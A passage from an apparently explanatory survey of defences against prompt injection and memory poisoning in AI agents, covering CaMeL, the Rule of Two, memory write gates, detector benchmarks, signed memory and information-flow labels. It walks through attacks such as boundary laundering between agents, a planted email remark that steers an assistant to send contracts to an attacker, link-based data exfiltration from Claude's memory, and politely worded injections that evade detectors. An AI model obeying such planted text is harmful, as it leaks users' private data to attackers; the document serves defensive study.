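No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which raises the question of whether the strongest models still need it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large test. A developer who relies on the model alone assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the benchmark. CaMeL's limit on new actions holds even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's instructions.

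### When one agent instructs another

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this happens using three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. A second agent reads the applications from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the applications to an outside address. A third agent sends messages.

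The planted instruction doesn't change the coordinator's program or the database agent's. But the coordinator includes the summary, which contains the instruction, in its message to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole message as its user's request, so it writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and emails the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it reduced completion of the professional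 tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers who cannot rebuild an agent around an interpreter can still limit which abilities it combines. The best-known check is for the lethal trifecta, seen earlier in the malicious pull request example: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

The external channel is easy to miss. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by giving the user a link to click. Users can also assemble the trifecta by connecting tools from different suppliers. Sometimes a single tool provides all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public reports written by anyone, access private projects and publish proposed changes.

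The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who makes the assistant delete the user's mail has stolen nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
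- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three within one session, the agent should not work autonomously. Its actions need approval from a person or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the office assistant. Such an agent can drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or B by having no access to private data. The office assistant can do neither, because its job is to handle all of the user's mail. The remaining option is to restrict C, so that the assistant can write only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft. The harness's check on new addresses, described earlier, partly enforces this restriction.

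*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), by the inventor of the trifecta, calls the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable. Meta itself says the rule is not enough on its own. For example, a user may approve a message without reading it, and the rule does not address less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer.

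### Why a per-session rule fails with memory

False information becomes a serious problem when the agent stores it. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but the office assistant's memory file carries text from one window to the next. The attack that defeats David C's rule about dropping privileges also defeats Meta's rule.

On Monday, the assistant reads a stranger's email but cannot send messages, so that session has A and B. On Thursday, it can send messages but opens no email, so that session appears to have only B and C. Each session complies with the rule when considered alone, but the line saved on Monday brings A into Thursday's session, which then has all three.

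The designer can fix this by counting a memory write as a change of state, which Meta's wording neither includes nor rules out. Monday's session would then have all three properties, and the user would have to approve every fact the assistant saves. The designer can instead count memory as untrustworthy input if an earlier session could have written a stranger's text to it. Thursday's session would then need approval before sending.

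The second option suits the office assistant better. The user can easily recognise a strange recipient, whereas a remark about where contracts go may look harmless when the assistant saves it. But once the assistant has read strangers' mail, it has property A in every later session that loads its memory. Labels on each stored line would let the harness relax the restriction when a session loads only trusted lines.

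### One email task in two designs

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to her manager. One email contains the remark that copies of signed contracts go to an archive address, and this time the stranger has also added an instruction to forward the latest contract there. In a partitioned design, the privileged model would write a program like this before the assistant opens any mail:

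```
mail = read_inbox("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
send_message(to="manager", body=summary)
```

| Event | Single context | Partitioned context |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the mail | The emails enter the context of the model that sends messages and saves facts | The emails go into a variable that only the quarantined model reads |
| The email asks for a contract | The model may call the message tool | The program has no step that opens or sends a contract |
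| The email mentions the archive address | The model may save the remark as a useful fact | The program has no step that writes to memory |
| The assistant sends the summary | The model can still change the recipient or add one | The program fixes the recipient, but the summary may repeat the remark |

The partition stops the theft, but the manager might still believe what the summary says about the archive. If the manager's own agent reads the summary, the planted text could manipulate that agent.

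Memory can also weaken this protection. If the user adds "and remember anything useful", the program needs a fourth line that saves part of the quarantined model's output. The remark about the archive address can then reach the memory file without breaking any rule about what controls the program.

The outcome on Thursday depends on where the harness loads that file. If the file goes into the privileged model's context, the model may write the archive address into its next program as though the user had supplied it. This is boundary laundering between two sessions instead of two agents. If the harness keeps the file in a variable, the address stays out of the privileged model's context, and a policy can reject recipients that come from memory.

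Under that safer arrangement, the privileged model would no longer be told that the user dislikes meetings before ten, so it could not plan around her preference. The harness could instead give it a short list of preferences that the user has entered or confirmed herself.

### Lost flexibility, higher cost and free text

The main objection to a fixed plan is that people use agents for tasks they cannot plan in advance. If the user tells the assistant to handle whatever a colleague asks for, the colleague's email has to determine the next action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. That seems right for sending a summary or announcing a holiday, but less convincing for a colleague's varied requests. The plan could still include branches for common requests and ask the user about the rest.

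CaMeL is also harder to add to an existing agent. The privileged model writes code to process results it never sees, so developers must describe the structure of every tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compares defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because fitting its interpreter and policies into the common test setup would have meant replacing the core of the defence.

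Extra model calls cost money. In the AgentDojo reruns, CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and AgentSys used about four times as many. A designer can reduce this cost by partitioning only the tasks that combine untrusted text with consequential actions. For example, one context is enough when a user asks the assistant to reword a paragraph she wrote herself.

Free text is the hardest problem because partitioning can't ensure that a summary is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide private data in non-printing characters, which even a careful user would miss. Where the task allows, a designer can replace free text with a number or a choice from a list. Otherwise, the quarantined model should receive only the data it needs, and its text should go to a person who knows that a stranger may have influenced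 it, not to another agent as an instruction or into memory as a fact.

### What products have adopted

The clearest examples of adopted defenses limit what an agent can send out, not what its model reads. In June 2026, Willison reported that OpenAI was introducing Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI says planted instructions can still appear in the content ChatGPT processes and affect its answers. Because the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, it is optional, and OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at higher risk.

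In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code in most plans. This mode decides whether to allow each action without asking the user. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that it could catch a malicious package that the agent runs by following a project's ordinary test instructions.

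Coding agents also use separate contexts when they hand work to subagents. But the harness sends the subagent its task as a user message, so untrusted text can pass from one context to the other, as it can between CaMeL agents.

A limit on outgoing data has to be exact, as a flaw in Claude's ordinary chat service shows. Its web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and could follow links on pages it had already opened. A planted instruction could not make it build a new address containing private data, but it could still send data through its choice of links. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used this to build a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. By following the links, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it had taken from its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic then stopped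 the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

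## Controlling what enters and leaves long-term memory

The facts stolen in the attack on Claude's web tool came from memory, so long-term memory gives an attacker something to steal as well as somewhere to plant text. Both risks grow as the agent keeps more. Before the agent stores anything, the designer has to decide whether the agent needs memory at all, how to divide that memory, who may write to each part, what form entries may take, when they expire and how the harness loads them. Checks on individual entries miss a lot, so it makes sense to add them only after making these decisions.

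### Whether to keep memory, and how to divide it

Most of the office assistant's tasks need no long-term memory. It can summarise the mail, chart a spreadsheet or send a contract using what the user gives it that day. It does need to know her preferences, but she could enter most of those on a settings page, which a stranger's email cannot change. Without memory, she would lose the facts that the assistant picks up on its own, such as which client prefers phone calls. Suppose she wants to keep those.

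*AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on agents, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant (one of several customer organisations on the same system), agent or group. Each part is a namespace, similar to a folder, with an identifier such as the user's in its path. The current session supplies the identifier, and separate access rules limit which paths each agent can open, so they block the request if an agent builds the wrong path. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* also recommends fixed access controls and warns against relying on prompts to keep the parts separate.

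AWS lists four common mistakes: sharing memory between agents or sessions by default, storing it unencrypted, letting every agent read and write the whole store, and loading entries without checking them for tampering. It also warns against setting access policies at launch and never revisiting them. Sharing memory is acceptable when deliberate. For example, a company's support agents can all read one store of product knowledge, provided it has its own namespace and each agent has explicit permission to use it.

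Dividing memory limits how far a poisoned entry spreads, but it does not keep the entry out. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant that gave each user a separate memory. An attack through a web page still poisoned the targeted user's memory, but no other user's.

The office assistant has only one user, so dividing its memory by kind of entry and by who may write each kind is more useful than dividing it by user. The periods in this table are only examples.

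| Part of memory | Who may write | Form of an entry | Expires | How it loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The user, or the assistant with her approval | One short statement | When she deletes it | Every session |
| Facts about her work | The assistant, after checks | A statement with a type, a source and a date | After 90 days | When a task needs it, as data |
| Task records | The harness | Fixed fields for task, tools and outcome | After 30 days | For similar tasks, as data |
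| Procedures | The assistant drafts, the user approves each version | Steps with named tools and recipients | On any change, until she approves again | When she asks for that procedure |

Expiry should run from the date when the text first entered memory. Yang and colleagues found that an agent acting on a poisoned entry can save the entry's content again, which could otherwise restart the expiry period.

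Microsoft describes retrieved memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth" and advises checking it again for malicious content when it is loaded. The harness should load facts below the system prompt and only a few at a time. HERMES does the opposite by loading a snapshot of the whole memory.

### Why procedures need stricter rules than facts

A false fact in memory does harm only if the model decides to use it. For example, an assistant that reads that contracts go to an archive address must still decide whether this matters for the current task. A stored procedure bypasses that decision because it already specifies what to do, and one with a broad description, such as "sending documents", runs for every task that matches it.

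The argument for strictness is that planted procedures have this greater impact, not that they succeed more often. In MPBench's tests of HERMES, conditional commands succeeded about twice as often as planted procedures.

An agent that refines its own procedures can entrench a step that an attacker has planted. The user should therefore approve every revision as well as the first version, and see exactly which steps have changed. If the procedure names its recipients, she can judge a revision more easily than most technical prompts because an unfamiliar address stands out.

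### Write gates

A write gate checks what the model has decided to save before it is stored. It has to cover all four write channels. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against checking only what users type, because tool results, messages from other agents and the merging of old records into new ones also write to memory.

The easiest way to control what enters memory is a narrow write policy. The system prompt can limit the assistant to saving the user's working hours, preferred formats and clients' contact habits, rather than useful facts about her work in general. Dash and colleagues call a precise policy the simplest first line of defence. Their evidence is OpenClaw's lower write rate, which may have other causes, but a narrow policy takes almost no effort to try.

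A policy in a prompt is still only a request to the model, so the harness should enforce what it can. AWS recommends three layers of validation:

1. A fixed schema rejects entries with missing fields, wrong types or too much text.
2. A content filter looks for injected instructions and forbidden topics, including text that an attacker has encoded or written with lookalike characters.
3. A context check asks whether the entry fits the current task.

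The stranger's remark about the archive address might fail the third check, because a request to summarise mail gives the assistant little reason to save a rule about contracts. It would fail the first check if the schema had no entry type for recipients, unless the assistant could put the address in a free-text field. Schemas should therefore have as few free-text fields as possible.

Microsoft also lists data that should never enter memory, including passwords, payment data and government identity numbers. It says an agent should never infer a user's health, race, religion or politics, and should store such facts only if the user states them. These rules reduce what an attacker can steal, but they don't prevent poisoning.

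Compaction needs its own check before the model writes the summary, because the summary mixes untrusted text with the user's words. One solution is to write two summaries. The assistant continues its session from a full summary, while the harness builds a separate summary for storage using only the user's messages and the harness's log of tool calls. The harness must use its own records to identify the user's messages and tool calls, since Dabirsiaghi showed that forged user messages can pass into a summary as genuine. AWS recommends another check before an agent merges older records.

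The last gate is human approval. AWS blocks clearly harmful entries and queues doubtful ones for a reviewer to investigate, with the agent, session, time and source attached. For the office assistant, the reviewer is the user. She should see the original sentence and its sender, because "Save that contract copies go to the archive?" sounds like her own office's rule unless she can see that it came from a stranger's address. She will also stop reading these prompts if they come too often, as users of coding agents did, so designers have to choose carefully which entries to show her.

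### What detectors catch

Dash and colleagues tested whether existing prompt-injection detectors could make that choice. They ran four on MPBench's attacks and harmless texts, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
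| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor did best. Its detector is a general language model with 70 billion parameters, compared with PIGuard's 86 million. PromptArmor still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, and adapting it made the overall result slightly worse.

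After retraining, CommandSans's false alarms fell from 45% to under 9%, and it caught more attacks. Dash and colleagues understate this improvement when they conclude that retraining does not meaningfully help. But CommandSans and PromptArmor still had gaps of about 30 points between their detection rates for strong-signal and weak-signal attacks. PIGuard's gap shrank to 1.67 points, partly because it caught fewer strong-signal attacks than before, and it still missed more than half of each kind.

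This pattern makes sense, because no amount of training on wording tells a detector which addresses a company really uses.

Changing only the tone of an attack can get it past a detector. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested PromptArmor, this time with GPT-5.4-mini, on two versions of the same attack emails. PromptArmor caught 85% of the emails written as orders but 6% of those written as polite requests or false statements. DataFilter caught none in either version.

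### Ten poisoned writes in ten thousand

Even PromptArmor's better figures are less reassuring when harmless entries far outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 memory writes, 10 of them poisoned, and the detector works as well on these entries as it did on MPBench's texts.

- Poisoned entries caught: 10 × 67.67% ≈ 7
- Harmless entries flagged: 9,990 × 1.00% ≈ 100

The detector raises about 107 alarms, and only one in 16 is real. Three poisoned entries get through. If the attacker uses only weak-signal attacks, about six get through and only one alarm in 25 is real.

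Whether this is tolerable depends on who reads the alarms. An assistant that proposes 20 writes each working day takes about two years to reach 10,000, so its user would see roughly one alarm a week. A company with a thousand such assistants would get about 200 a day, nearly all false. Blocking every flagged entry automatically removes the need to review alarms, but it discards a hundred good memories to stop seven bad ones.

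PromptArmor's 1.00% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test on about 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts. If that was the sample, there were three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

### What the checks cost when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured false alarms by running four memory defences on five long conversations that contained no attack. Each condition ran three times with the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A filter for known injection phrases never fired. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%).

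A check at retrieval did worse. Another call to the same model judged each retrieved memory on its own, without the user's question or the message the memory came from. The check dropped 2.2% of the memories, but because each question draws on ten of them, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 dropped memories found a reason to drop them in the content of only two.

None of this measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points. The two model-based checks together increased token use by 4.5%. Bhowmik had earlier attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the retrieval check, but then found that most of it came from running the check and the baseline on different models.

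These drawbacks are small, but the test traffic was friendly conversation. It included no emails or tool results, which more often contain suspicious-looking text. Bhowmik also did not test whether the defences stop attacks. The results suggest checking entries when they are written, because the model still has a record of who said what. But the two checks used different prompts and ran at different times, so timing may not explain the whole difference in results.

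### Good memories as a defence

An attack on memory may work mainly when the memory is empty. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examined this by repeating MINJA, the attack in which one user of a shared medical agent plants notes that redirect questions about one patient to another's records. The experiment used one pair of patients, one target question and 50 wordings of the false note. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

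| Legitimate memories at the start | Memories retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six legitimate entries were enough to defeat most attempts when the agent retrieved three memories. Retrieving more brought the poisoned entries back into the context. The last two rows also used four planted queries instead of two, but that alone made little difference.

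Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. That may be too optimistic, because the protection came from how closely the stored entries matched the new question, not from how many there were. The agent looked for stored questions with nearly the same characters as the new one. Two of the six entries concerned the targeted patient, and they resembled the clean question more closely than the planted entries did, because the planted entries also contained a second patient's number. An attacker can choose a subject on which the memory holds nothing. The office assistant has no other entry about where contract copies go, so no legitimate entry would rank above the stranger's remark. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with fifty harmless conversations, the attack disappeared in one memory system but kept working in another, which fits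 this reading.

Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gives each proposed memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model judges whether the agent's output is safe, relevant and correct, and further checks adjust the score. Only high-scoring entries are stored. Their scores then decline with age, and entries whose scores fall too low are no longer retrieved.

A test of the defence used 101 poisoned queries, with the same model serving as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so filtering by score at retrieval would have removed none of them.

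The score compared answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a working agent doesn't have. It still failed because it measured the guard model's confidence, which can be as high for a well-phrased false note as for a true one.

### Scoring what an entry could do

*When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a defence called AM-Sentry, which combines a check before storage with another at retrieval. The check before storage comes in three strengths. The weakest asks a judge model only whether an entry will be useful. The middle one has the judge score four properties from 0 to 1, and ordinary code then computes

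U = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

V = type × (1 − origin)

The code stores an entry if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. The type value is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.0 for a fact. The origin value for an untrusted email is 0.2.

These formulas let so much through because an attacker only has to avoid phrasing a remark as an order, as the archive address shows. If the judge classes the remark as a fact, V is zero whoever sent it. If the judge classes it as a workflow from an untrusted email, V is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, still just under the limit. With scores of 0.5 for utility and trust, U is 0.5, and the remark goes into memory.

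The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist, considers an entry's effect as well as its wording, and rejects the entry outright if it could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. A second judge then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first judge. The second judge receives only the scores and information about the source, so planted text has little chance of influencing it too.

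The AM-Sentry evaluation covered 16 attack scenarios, delivered through emails and calendar invitations, on five memory agents and four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the planted texts entered memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did. These figures are for the politely worded versions, which were the hardest to detect.

- The weakest check let through about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and nearly everything with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
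- The middle check still admitted 70% or more with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.
- The strictest admitted an average of 15% with those three models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist.
- With the retrieval check added to the strictest version, attacks succeeded in under 12% of cases, or 20% with Llama.

The agents lost little usefulness. The researchers gave each one a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested its recall and tool use. On A-MEM, one of the five agents, the similarity between its answers and the reference answers fell by at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. Other agents lost more, especially with Llama, which blocked many legitimate entries. But the test covered only 32 events, and a user might not notice that a fact had been discarded until months later.

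The attackers in this test did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Someone who had read the checklist could write emails to fit it. The judge also scores the origin of an entry, and a forged sender could influence that score. The harness can usually identify which account or tool a message came from, so it should supply the origin score itself.

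### What a certificate covers

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proves an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed. Sharma argues that a fixed filter that judges entries only by their content cannot offer such a limit, because an attacker can always find fluent, relevant text that passes. The exception is a filter that rejects everything, which would be useless.

In SMSR, a server first signs each legitimate memory entry, using a secret key to compute a code from the entry, its session and its timestamp. At retrieval, the harness discards any entry without a valid code. This reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero.

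AWS recommends the same technique and says it catches poisoning attempts. It catches tampering with stored entries, but not the attacks that matter most for the office assistant. When a stranger's email leads the assistant to save a false fact, the assistant writes the entry itself, so the server signs it. In Sharma's tests, attacks through signed entries succeeded in 93–100% of cases when signatures were the only defense.

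For these attacks SMSR adds random sampling. The harness retrieves 20 signed entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the harness returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, the calculation is:

Chance that a draw contains it = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

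Chance that at least three of five draws do = 10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This assumes the worst case, in which every draw that includes the poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The measured rate in 450 trials was 8.0%. When an attacker instead planted the entry by talking to a live agent, SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned entries accumulate. With two among the 20, the limit is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. To bring it back to 10%, the harness would have to retrieve 39 entries in the first case and 57 in the second. Sharma suggests write quotas and a filter for near-duplicates to keep the number of poisoned entries down. However, an agent that records its own sessions can add copies of them without further work by the attacker.

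The limit also holds only if nobody steals the key, every write passes through the signing server, and the memory contains enough legitimate entries to fill the pool. With only ten legitimate entries and one poisoned one, the limit rises to 41.5%, and the measured rate was 37.8%.

The judge must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. Each test scenario specified both the correct answer and the attacker's, but in real use nobody supplies these. The harness returns the most common label, but the proof counts only outright majorities, so it leaves out ties such as two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither.

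SMSR lowered the share of harmless questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%, and it uses ten model calls per question instead of one. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a company's policy helpdesk. SMSR suits the office assistant less well because it votes on answers, and the assistant would have to draft five actions and hold them all back before taking any.

Sharma also tested a simpler defence, modelled on an earlier system, A-MemGuard. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they disagree. Attacks succeeded in only 3.8% of trials, though the defence offers no guarantee. But the test questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model could not know without memory, so the comparison would presumably reject true policies too.

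None of these defences establishes who wrote the words in an entry. A valid signature on the archive address would show only that the assistant had saved it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that checks on an entry's content and on its derivation history both fail once the agent's own summary has made a stranger's text look trustworthy, so the system has to bind each entry to its origin at the time of writing.

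## Tracking where stored text came from

A text's provenance is a record of its source and of what went into it. On Thursday, the office assistant's memory file contained a line about an archive address but not who had supplied it. If the harness had stored the line's source, it could have refused to copy a contract to an address from a stranger's email, no matter how natural the wording was.

### What the record holds and who writes it

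*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory entry six fields. The fields for the archive address might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Copies of signed contracts go to the archive address | The model |
| Source | An email from an outside sender | The tool that fetched the email |
| Trust level | External | A fixed rule for that source |
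| History | The assistant extracted it while summarising mail | The harness's log |
| Risk | Names a recipient for outgoing messages | The message tool's definition |
| Derived from outside content | Yes | The source and the history |

Louck also records when the agent wrote the entry and which part of memory it belongs to.

Only the first field comes from the model. The harness has to write the rest, because an attacker who can influence the model's text can also make that text claim that the user confirmed something. Xu and colleagues tested provenance recorded only as text. Two small models added readable source notes to the memories they wrote, with no check on later actions, and attacks succeeded in 97% and 100% of the synthetic cases. Asking a model to infer the provenance when the agent was about to act did no better. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive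 one let through 98% of attacks.

Their own system compares an entry's recorded trust level with the risk of the action. An entry from an outside source may be enough to justify reading something, but sending a message or making a payment requires an entry the user has confirmed. No attack got past this check while the records were intact. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, the system treated the affected entries as unknown and still blocked every attack, but the success rate of legitimate tasks fell to 81%. Forged records did more harm than missing ones, and about 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of cases had false confirmations.

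The records therefore belong somewhere the agent's file tools cannot reach. An assistant like OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files it can edit, would need a separate store for them.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control uses provenance by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label through every computation and checking it before an action. Here the label shows the data's integrity, meaning the level of trust assigned to its source.

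The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). They form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a defined combination, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Text derived from several inputs takes the lowest level of trust among them. In the last step, the harness refuses a privileged action if untrusted data determined the choice of action or supplied an argument that must be trusted. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep state between requests, traces this rule to Biba's 1977 integrity model.

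A second label can protect secrets by listing who may read each text. When two texts are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if the user and her client may read a contract, and the user and her manager may read a note about it, only the user may read a text that draws on both. The harness would then stop the assistant from sending that text to the client.

### FIDES

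The simplest way to apply integrity labels is to give the agent's whole context a single label. But then opening one email makes the whole context untrusted, and the harness must refuse every privileged action for the rest of the session.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that avoids this. Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables, but its planning model works step by step and still sees whatever is trusted.

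1. The harness labels each field of a tool result. In an email, it might label the date trusted and the body untrusted.
2. If a field is less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. For the message tool, the policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body.

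Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what an email says. For example, the user may ask for a calendar entry whenever someone requests a meeting by email. The quarantined model can check an email for such a request and return yes or no, and FIDES records in the label that the answer carries only one bit. A single bit cannot contain a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on the answer, although an attacker could still cause an unwanted calendar entry.

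Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded with the policy checks off and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
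| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, one label for the context, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the single-label agent, but far fewer than the agent with no checks. Some of the loss was intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

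The perfect security result depends on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real designer has no list of the attacks to expect. The result shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but it doesn't show that a designer will choose them correctly. Costa and colleagues also discounted three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES with checks on. The cases they discounted in general included attacks that only changed the text the agent produced. That is reasonable for a test of actions, but changed text can still end up in memory.

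FIDES tracks labels within one task. To protect memory, the harness would have to save each entry's label and restore it when loading the entry. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls for restrictions on data to stay enforceable when the data passes between tasks or agents.

### One untrusted entry in twenty

Suppose the harness condenses 20 memory entries into one summary. The user or her employer supplied 19 of them, and the other came from a web page about a client. Under the combination rule, the summary's label is

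T ⊔ T ⊔ … ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

If one entry in a summary of 20 is untrusted, the whole summary becomes untrusted, and the 19 trusted entries in it can no longer support a privileged action. If each entry independently has a 5% chance of being untrusted, this would happen to 64% of such summaries (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The harness can instead sort the entries by label and have the model write two summaries in separate contexts, a trusted one from the 19 entries and an untrusted one from the web page.

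When trusted and untrusted text are summarized separately, neither summary can combine facts from both. Suppose a trusted entry gives 20 August as the deadline for renewing a client's contract, and an untrusted web page lists the client's office as closed for all of August. A joint summary would include the conclusion that the renewal should be signed in July. With separate summaries, the assistant can reach that conclusion only by loading both, and any plan it makes from them is untrusted. It could still suggest the earlier date to the user, who can decide whether to use it.

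Xu and colleagues use finer labels. They give each claim in a summary that bears on an action, such as a recipient or an account number, the lowest trust level among the sources that support it. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software matches the call's arguments to stored claims. If several entries match, it uses the least trusted one. Even in a joint summary, the 19 entries would keep their authority and the archive address would still have none. But this only works for values that software can match. The advice to sign in July comes from two entries and may not resemble either.

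### Three ways to launder a label

Labels protect the agent only while they stay attached to the text. Louck describes three ways untrusted text can lose its label, and an outsider who can only write content can use any of them.

The first is the agent's own summary. When the office assistant reworded the stranger's remark, the new sentence looked like the assistant's own knowledge. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow in future, and the agent might store this as the user's own workflow. In their tests on tasks derived from AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of poisoned memories presented outside content as the user's history or something similar. The rate was 99% for one model even though only 8% of attacks on it led to the harmful action. The memories from the other attacks were still stored and could do damage later.

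*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with Progent, a security tool that derives an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. In one case, a user asked a banking agent about her spending in March, and a planted transaction told the agent to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment because the question did not call for one. The session then reached its limit and was summarized, and the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work. Because the harness inserted the summary as a user message, Progent treated it as a request and permitted the payment.

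Claude Code and Codex put the summary in the user's position in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. In 30 banking tests with a summary in that position, Progent's new permissions named the attacker's account 16 times. When the researchers supplied the same text as a tool result instead, the new permissions named the account in none of 28 tests.

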